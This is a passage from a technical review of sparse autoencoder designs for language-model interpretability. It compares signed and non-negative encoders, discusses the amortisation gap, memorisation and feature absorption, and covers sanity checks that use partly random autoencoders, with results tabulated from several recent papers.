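| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 |
| Difference-in-Means | 80.6 | 75.8 |

AbsTopK beat the other two encoders on both scores at all four layers tested. Difference-in-Means had a higher HarmBench score than AbsTopK at three of the four layers, but AbsTopK's MMLU score was as high or higher there. This is a good result for an unsupervised method. But the test pushes the model in only one direction, so it doesn't show that the two signs of a latent have opposite meanings.

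Comparing encoders at equal width also favours AbsTopK. Suppose each of the m latents in an AbsTopK encoder is replaced by two, the original and a copy with its encoder row, bias and decoder column negated. An ordinary TopK encoder with these 2m latents gives the same reconstructions, because the k largest of the doubled pre-activations are the k largest absolute values of the original ones. AbsTopK is therefore a TopK encoder of twice the width whose latents must come in opposite pairs. Some of its advantage could come from the extra width, and a comparison with a TopK dictionary twice as wide would help test this.

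### A threshold on each side

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, did compare different widths. Their encoder, published in May 2026, adds signs to the gated design. It has two thresholds per latent, one on each side of zero, and the latent is zero between them. Outside that range it keeps its sign, and nothing is subtracted from its value. With thresholds of 1 and −1, and the scales and offsets left out, the encoder compares with a two-sided soft threshold as follows:

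| Projection onto the latent's direction | Two-sided soft threshold | Sign-aware gated encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

The two thresholds can be at different distances from zero, but adding a bias to symmetric thresholds has the same effect. Suppose a latent is active above 3 and below −1. If we subtract 1 from its gate value, the thresholds become 2 and −2. Wieciech and colleagues recommend the symmetric version, which did as well as the asymmetric one in their tests.

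Training works much as it does for gated encoders, with the same kind of auxiliary loss for the gates and a penalty on gate values beyond either threshold. The auxiliary loss is essential. Without it, only about two latents were active per token at every penalty strength, and 98% of latents were dead.

The sign-aware encoder works as intended when the data are signed. In one test, Wieciech and colleagues generated data from 128 signed axes in 512 dimensions. The sign-aware encoder reached a squared error of 0.00996 with 128 latents. An ordinary gated encoder needed 256 latents to reach the same error, and with 128 its error was 0.01298.

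They trained the sign-aware encoder with 16,384 latents on real activations from the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and compared it with gated encoders of the same width and twice the width. The table gives differences in the share of variance explained at an L0 of 64, averaged over three training runs. A positive number means the sign-aware encoder explained more.

| Activations | Against gated, 32,768 latents | Against gated, 16,384 latents |
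|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | +0.017 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | +0.013 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 |

The last column shows that the gated encoder did about as well with half as many latents. This makes it less impressive that the sign-aware encoder matched the larger gated encoder at half the width, which is the result Wieciech and colleagues emphasise. Doubling the gated encoder's dictionary raised the variance it explained by at most about 0.001, and on the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B the smaller dictionary did better. Many of the extra latents were dead. The share of dead latents was 0.35 to 0.82 lower in the sign-aware encoder than in the full-width gated one. These results show that the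 sign-aware encoder uses its dictionary more fully, especially on MLP outputs, but they don't show that half the latents in an ordinary dictionary are redundant opposites.

They calculate that if a share p of all features comes in exact opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs a fraction 1 − p/2 of the original width. Halving the dictionary without losing any features would therefore require every feature to have an exact opposite.

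Signs alone also don't guarantee a good encoder. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, the three designs gave:

| Encoder | Negative latents allowed? | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-aware gated | Yes | 74.1% | 1% |
| Gated | No | 71.1% | 74% |
| AbsTopK | Yes | 66.6% | 0% |

AbsTopK did worst here, although none of its latents were dead. This may be partly because it had separate encoder weights, while the gated encoders reused their decoder columns. A hybrid of the sign-aware magnitude path and a fixed budget explained 72.4%.

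### When AbsTopK reconstructs worse than TopK

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello disagree most clearly with Zhu and colleagues in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also from May 2026. They asked whether two training runs on the same data produce the same dictionary and codes. Non-negative codes looked like an obstacle, because the classical theorems on recovering sparse codes allow signed codes and require that no two dictionary columns are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. If the dictionary contains both v and −v, a signed code can represent 2v in two ways, as 2 on v or as −2 on −v.

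AbsTopK did much better than TopK on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with signed strengths. The squared error fell from 0.447 to 0.318, and the average cosine similarity between matched decoder columns from two runs rose from 0.61 to 0.94.

They then trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on activations from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model. After matching the latents of two runs, they measured how similar the dictionaries were and how much the supports overlapped, calculated as the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. The table includes two extensions of AbsTopK. One adds a training penalty that discourages overlap between columns used together. The other uses the same penalty and a five-step encoder.

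| Model | Encoder | Squared error | Overlap of supports | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| | AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| | The same, five steps | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.836 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.862 |
| | AbsTopK with penalty | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.846 |
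| | The same, five steps | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.807 |

AbsTopK had a 7% higher error than TopK on Pythia and an 8% higher error on DINOv2. It was more stable between runs, but mainly on Pythia, where its overlap of 0.631 means that roughly 31 of the 40 active latents matched, compared with about 23 for TopK. On DINOv2, about 27 matched for both methods.

AbsTopK also did worse than TopK on SAEBench, scoring 0.330 against 0.381 for removing spurious correlations and 0.031 against 0.043 for disrupting one classifier selectively. Zhu and colleagues had found AbsTopK's most consistent lead on these two tasks. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the first task may favour TopK because it removes a concept by setting latents to zero, and zero clearly represents absence only in a non-negative code. That can't be the whole explanation, since Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of test and got the opposite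 result.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that the difference in reconstruction error comes from differences in the training procedure, to which they found both error and stability very sensitive. Their procedure included an auxiliary loss against dead latents, and they used 512 million tokens for the language model. Zhu and colleagues trained on about 123 million activation vectors, with wider dictionaries and mostly larger budgets, and don't mention such a loss in their description of training. If many of their TopK latents died, signed activations would have helped by giving each surviving latent two uses. This is a guess, since neither group tested it.

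### Negative cross-talk

AbsTopK can reconstruct worse than a non-negative encoder, but the extra error must come from the encoder or from training. Every non-negative code with k active latents is also a valid signed code, so for a given dictionary the best signed code is at least as good as the best non-negative one.

Cross-talk is a likely reason. When features overlap negatively, a ReLU removes the resulting pre-activations for free, but a signed encoder has to tell them apart from real negative values. For the input v₁ in the example of five unit vectors in the plane, a one-sided threshold has to exclude only the neighbours' pre-activations of 0.309, whereas a two-sided one also has to exclude the −0.809 of the other two latents:

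| | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths of v₁ with the right support, for threshold θ | θ to 3.24θ | θ to 1.24θ |
| Squared error for v₁ with a budget of k = 2 | 10% | 65% |

The same problem appears in large dictionaries. In the earlier calculation with 24,576 random directions and fifty features present, a threshold of 0.5 let through about 600 false latents per input. A threshold on both sides would double that to about 1,200, unless the features come in exact opposite pairs. In that case, the signed dictionary needs only half as many latents, and the number falls back to about 600.

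Nelson and colleagues' other results also point to the encoder. On the artificial data, the supports from two runs of the AbsTopK encoder overlapped by only 0.487. An iterative search using the same dictionaries raised this to 0.914. The five-step encoder, which feeds each code back in before selecting again, lowered the error on that data from 0.318 to 0.001. It also had the lowest error on both real models, although its codes and dictionaries were less stable than TopK's. Nelson and colleagues did not try a five-step encoder with non-negative latents, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on allowing negative latents.

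### The case for non-negative codes

The older argument for non-negativity comes from non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes data as sums of non-negative parts with non-negative weights, so no part can cancel what another contributes. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2015) applied this idea to autoencoders by penalising negative weights. With 196 latents trained on handwritten digits, the resulting autoencoder learned recognisable strokes and dots. Its reconstruction error was 1.88, compared with 7.50 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 2.81 for non-negative matrix factorisation.

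This is evidence for additive parts, but only indirect evidence for non-negative latents. The ordinary autoencoder in that comparison used a sigmoid, so its latents were never negative either, and the improvement came from constraining the weights.

Sparse autoencoders for language models allow negative decoder weights, which weakens the argument about cancellation. For example, if two latents have decoder columns (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) and both have the value 1, their contributions add up to (1, 0, 1). The second coordinate cancels even though neither latent is negative. A non-negative code guarantees only that a latent never subtracts its own column.

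A better argument for non-negativity is that some features have no obvious opposite. For example, a token is in Korean or it isn't. A non-negative latent for such a feature is easy to interpret, because zero means the feature is absent and a larger value means it is more strongly present. A signed latent can also take negative values, which the feature doesn't need and which training may use for something unrelated.

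Wieciech and colleagues worked out what this costs. Suppose two features of equal strength appear equally often but never together, and their directions have cosine similarity c, which is zero or negative. The best single line for both loses a share (1 + c)/2 of their squared length:

| Cosine similarity of the two features | Share lost by using one latent |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| −0.98 | 1% |
| −0.8 | 10% |
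| 0 | 50% |

Reconstruction error discourages unrelated features from sharing a latent, but it doesn't prevent this, and it doesn't depend on what the features mean. Two features with opposite directions can share a latent without increasing the error, even if they have nothing else in common.

### One concept or two

This seems to happen often. In a blinded audit by Wieciech and colleagues, judges looked for a nameable opposition between the two sides of a latent. They rarely found one in either the sign-aware encoder or the baselines, including pairs of nearly opposite latents in ordinary gated encoders. One signed latent, for example, contrasted "Parent Revolution" with media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Male and female may therefore be an unusually tidy example.

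The signed latents worked in both directions when the researchers intervened on them, while pairs of supposedly opposite non-negative latents did not. This is useful for steering but is weaker evidence about what the latents mean, because adding and subtracting the same small vector tends to have opposite effects on a model whatever the vector represents.

The word analogies don't settle whether latents should be signed either, because they depend only on differences between vectors. If "king" has a value of 0 on a gender latent and "queen" has a value of 1, a single non-negative latent reproduces the analogy as well as a signed one. But if the vectors for words such as "table" lie halfway between the two ends, that latent will be active at about 0.5 on most of the vocabulary, and the code won't be sparse. A signed latent helps when most words are neutral and the others fall on both sides,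 because it can be 0 on the neutral words.

It also matters whether both ends can be present at once. Suppose one activation vector represents a man and a woman at equal strength. If the two directions are exactly opposite, they cancel in the network, and no encoder can recover them. If their cosine similarity is −0.8, the sum is not zero, and two separate latents could represent both people. A single signed latent can't distinguish the presence of both from a weaker version of one or from neither.

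One signed latent can represent two almost exactly opposite directions with very little loss, as with many of the dense antipodal pairs that disappear under signed selection. There is little evidence that most other features have opposites. A researcher who uses a signed encoder should probably label the positive and negative sides of each latent separately and test whether they are opposites rather than assume it.

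## What a sparse code can still get wrong

All the encoders so far can keep L0 far below d, which rules out a dense copy of the input. But L0 measures only how many latents are active. The active latents may still be the wrong ones, or the dictionary may contain nothing that explains the data.

### Why one pass is not enough

O'Neill and colleagues study the amortisation gap, the difference between the code a one-pass encoder gives and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. They consider inputs made from m features in fewer than m dimensions, where at least two features can be present together, and assume that the feature directions overlap little enough for a slower method to recover every sparse code exactly. They prove that a linear map followed by a ReLU can't recover all of these codes exactly.

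Suppose such an encoder gets every code right. Latent i must then equal 1 when feature i is present alone at strength 1, and it must still equal 1 when feature j is also present. Because the pre-activation is linear in the input, feature j must contribute exactly zero to latent i, so w_i·v_j = 0.

This holds for every pair, so the m × m matrix of dot products w_i·v_j is zero off the diagonal. Its diagonal entries are nonzero because each latent must respond to its own feature, so the matrix has rank m. But it is also the product of an m × d matrix and a d × m matrix, so its rank is at most d, which is a contradiction.

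Negative cross-talk of this kind is why the ReLU encoder for three vectors in the plane halved both latents when two features were present.

The proof assumes only one thing about the activation function, that an active latent outputs its pre-activation unchanged. This is also true of JumpReLU and TopK, so the proof applies to them too.

The theorem requires exact values for every possible combination, so one small error on a rare input is enough to create a gap. The support-recovery theorems described earlier allow rare failures, so they don't contradict this one. We need experiments to measure how large the gap is.

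O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They matched each true feature to a latent and averaged the correlations, so perfect recovery would score 1. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, adding a wide hidden layer raised the score by about 0.1. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the gain was slightly larger.

They also compared methods that had to learn their own dictionaries. Sparse coding, which searches for each code iteratively both during and after training, scored over 10% higher than the rest. Searching only after training, with a trained autoencoder's dictionary, did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder. This suggests that training with a one-pass encoder also produces a worse dictionary.

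Three methods each learned 16,896 latents from real activations in layer 9 of the smallest GPT-2. A language model described a sample of the latents based on the texts that activated them most strongly, and a second model used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each latent. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of those predictions.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | L0 | Median F1 |
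|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass ReLU | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| ReLU with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

(The L0 of the iterative method ignores values below 0.00001, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it for this scale.)

The hidden layer has 8,448 units, so the final pre-activations can vary in up to 8,448 dimensions instead of 768, which relaxes the rank limit in the proof. Here the hidden layer improved every measure in the table, except that it did not improve on the iterative method's L0.

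O'Neill and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that encoders must be simple for latents to be interpretable. But the evidence doesn't address Bricken and colleagues' worry about finding features the model itself can't access, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

### New combinations of known features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether autoencoders can handle familiar features in unfamiliar combinations. In most of its artificial data, ten features are active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test. A classifier then predicts from the code whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

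The task is solvable. With the true dictionary, FISTA (a fast version of the proximal gradient method) allowed about 97% accuracy on the new combinations for up to 10,000 features.

With 100 features in 47 dimensions, classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates, reached 88%. A linear classifier on the raw inputs reached 68%, and all the autoencoders scored lower. More training data didn't close the gap.

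To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The recovery score, measured as in O'Neill's experiments, stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for classical dictionary learning. They concluded that the dictionary is the main problem and the encoder a smaller one.

Part of this failure looks like ordinary copying, though. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90% of their latents, or roughly 90 for a 47-dimensional input. Their training used a sparsity coefficient of only 0.0001. As a check, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the penalty in FISTA, but that can't fix a dictionary already learned under a weak penalty. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with autoencoders that are actually sparse.

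TopK can't activate too many latents, and it learned a much better dictionary. With 100 features, the dictionary's columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA reached a recovery score of 0.87 using them. But only about half of the latents the TopK encoder selected were correct, so at this size the encoder seems to be a larger problem than the dictionary.

The results at 5,000 features are much worse. TopK activated about ten latents per input, and 3% of them were correct. But the training set contained only 5,000 inputs, so each feature appeared in about ten of them, and classical dictionary learning failed too. The paper is also inconsistent about TopK's dictionary at larger sizes. Its advantage vanishes according to the text, but its similarity stays above 0.9 throughout according to a figure caption.

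A more expressive encoder doesn't necessarily help with new combinations of features. In a small example with three features in a plane, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an autoencoder on features 1 and 2 together and on 2 and 3 together. With an extra hidden layer of 256 units, it recovered the features in those pairs almost perfectly. But when features 1 and 3 appeared together, it represented them using the pairs from training.

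We can't yet run this test on a language model, because nobody has a benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead compared how well the codes could be used to classify ordinary text. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8% for classical dictionary learning, 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. The ordering is the same as on the artificial data, but the differences are small and the test contains no new combinations.

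Changing the activation function can improve the dictionary and prevent an encoder from activating far too many latents, but it doesn't let a one-pass encoder revise which latents are active. An iterative encoder, such as the five-step one that Nelson and colleagues tried, can revise them over several steps.

### Memorising instead of copying

An autoencoder could also give every training vector its own latent, so that each code has one active latent and reconstructs its vector exactly. Such a code is as sparse as possible, but it is no more informative than a numbered list of the vectors.

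Dorrell shows that an L1 penalty favours this solution if the dictionary is wide enough. Suppose two latents with values a and b and decoder columns c₁ and c₂ reconstruct a vector. Their L1 norm is a + b. We can replace them with one new latent whose column points along ac₁ + bc₂. The new latent needs the value

‖ac₁ + bc₂‖ ≤ a + b

to give the same reconstruction. The two sides are equal only if c₁ and c₂ are the same, so the replacement otherwise lowers the penalty. With perpendicular columns and a = b = 1, for example, the L1 norm falls from 2 to about 1.41. If latents are plentiful, we can repeat this for every vector until each has one latent of its own.

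The saving is large in the earlier example of 768-dimensional vectors with an average squared length of 768. These three codes all reconstruct exactly:

| Code | L0 | L1 | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-splitting copy | 768 | 613 | 1,536 |
| Sparse code | 50 | 196 | 24,576 |
| One latent per vector | 1 | 28 | One for each vector |

The L1 penalty, which is high for a dense copy of the input, is thus lowest when the autoencoder memorises its activation vectors. In practice, the autoencoder has too few latents to memorise them all. Even the widest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had only one latent for about every 61,000 activation vectors.

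Testing on held-out vectors would also reveal complete memorisation, because a code that had memorised its training vectors would reconstruct new ones less well, while a copy reconstructs both equally well. If the vectors were random directions in 768 dimensions, even the closest of a billion memorised vectors would explain only about 5% of a new vector's squared length. Real activations are much less spread out, so the gap between training and held-out reconstruction would be smaller.

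The optimum doesn't always need a separate latent for each vector. Vectors on the same ray from the decoder bias can share one because they differ only in strength, and vectors very close to the bias need none. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. The sparsest solution is also a sensible description of data like these.

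But when features combine, each combination can have its own ray. If 100 features appear in pairs at fixed strengths, there are 4,950 possible combinations, and many more if the strengths vary. A wide dictionary can lower the sparsity penalty by storing the combinations instead of the features.

Dorrell also derives a test for whether adding another latent could lower the loss. In the notation used here, it could if any input has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2. At λ = 1.7, that limit is 0.85, while the sparse code that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained has a typical error of length √76.8, or about 8.8. A wider dictionary can therefore nearly always lower the loss, although a latent used for just one vector barely changes the average.

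### Partial memorising

The same replacement can distort a dictionary of ordinary size. Suppose a model adds the direction c₁ for any dog and a perpendicular direction c₂ for labradors, so a labrador gives c₁ + c₂. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both kinds of input:

| Dictionary | Code for another dog | Code for a labrador | L1 for a labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ and c₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
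| c₁ and (c₁ + c₂)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has no extra latents and gives a sparser code, but its "dog" latent doesn't activate for labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption. A ReLU encoder can compute this code exactly, with the rows c₁ − c₂ and √2c₂, so the amortisation gap doesn't cause the problem.

A related effect, feature splitting, appears when researchers widen a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters. Dorrell explains both effects with a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. The condition rules out any latent that is active only when another latent is active.

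Dorrell checked the condition on the layer-8 GPT-2 autoencoder. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it on the kind of text used for training, but violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Training with this objective therefore avoids a clean hierarchy, in which a general latent and a specific one are active together, even if the language model contains one.

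JumpReLU and TopK don't remove the pressure to merge features, because training still favors codes that explain more with fewer active latents. With a penalty of λ per active latent, merging two latents into one reduces the total penalty by λ. With TopK, merging them lets another latent be active, which the autoencoder can use to reduce its error elsewhere.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

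Researchers usually judge an autoencoder on a language model by its reconstructions and by how interpretable or useful its latents seem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) examines whether an autoencoder could score well on such measures without finding the right features.

The experiments began with artificial data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. One of the four designs was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which arranges its dictionary as a hierarchy.

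When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the feature directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

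A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well even if its latents have the wrong directions. There are about 10⁵² ways to choose 20 latents from 3,200, so in only 100 dimensions, some choice will fit almost any vector fairly well.

This test is demanding because the data has too few dimensions for reliable recovery. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that reliably recovering sparse codes with k of m features active takes about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, even with the true dictionary. That is about 203 dimensions here, twice as many as the data has. For 24,576 features with 50 active, it is about 620, which is below GPT-2's 768. Recovery rates may therefore be higher in real models than in this test, but TopK's success shows that the directions could be found here when all features were equally common.

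### Partly random autoencoders

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three versions that were partly random:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random columns throughout training.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, while training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its columns, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

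They trained these on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The results for BatchTopK, averaged over three runs, were:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
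| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can identify a concept, such as a text's language, from the single best latent or the best five. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

Interpretability scores were close too. When a language model used descriptions of the latents to predict their activity, it was right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of latents scored above 70%.

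Korznikov and colleagues say that the partly random versions "match" trained autoencoders, which slightly overstates their results. Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. But the margins are often small, and it is worrying that an autoencoder with so many random weights comes this close.

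The causal editing scores also need careful interpretation because they average success in changing the target fact with success in preserving the others. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, since it would preserve all the other facts without changing the target. On the Llama layer, a frozen-decoder JumpReLU autoencoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained one. We can learn very little from similar scores on that layer, but the gaps at Gemma's layer 12 are more informative.

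The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because training could give each column a large component along a real feature. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to some perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen column, meaning a similarity of at least 0.8, is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This calculation doesn't exclude partial matches below that threshold. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which still allows a perpendicular component of about 0.31, variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

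The other two versions are also partly trained. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn which inputs should activate each latent, and probing measures that. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for probing, although some of its 73,728 random directions will track a concept by chance.

### Random transformers

Another control is to randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder, as Heap and colleagues did in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). Korznikov and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that autoencoders find features even in transformers with no learned structure.

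A random transformer still processes real text, though, and each token has the same random embedding every time it occurs. A latent that responds to one word, or to a group of words that often appear together, can therefore look meaningful even though the model has learned nothing. Such a latent reflects the input text, so an interpretable latent in a trained model isn't by itself evidence of something the model learned.

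Partly random autoencoders test how much of a score depends on learning the dictionary or the encoder, while random transformers test how much depends on what the language model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines alongside any new design and comparing each measure separately over several runs.

It is hard to say whether a different activation function would help here. TopK recovered the true directions best both in the artificial data and on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. With k = 100, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.83 for TopK and at most 0.50 for the other designs.

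On Gemma's activations, partly random TopK autoencoders scored nearly as well as the fully trained one, as had the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage is an artefact of simple artificial data. That doesn't quite follow, because measures that barely separate trained autoencoders from partly random ones might not detect a real improvement in the features.
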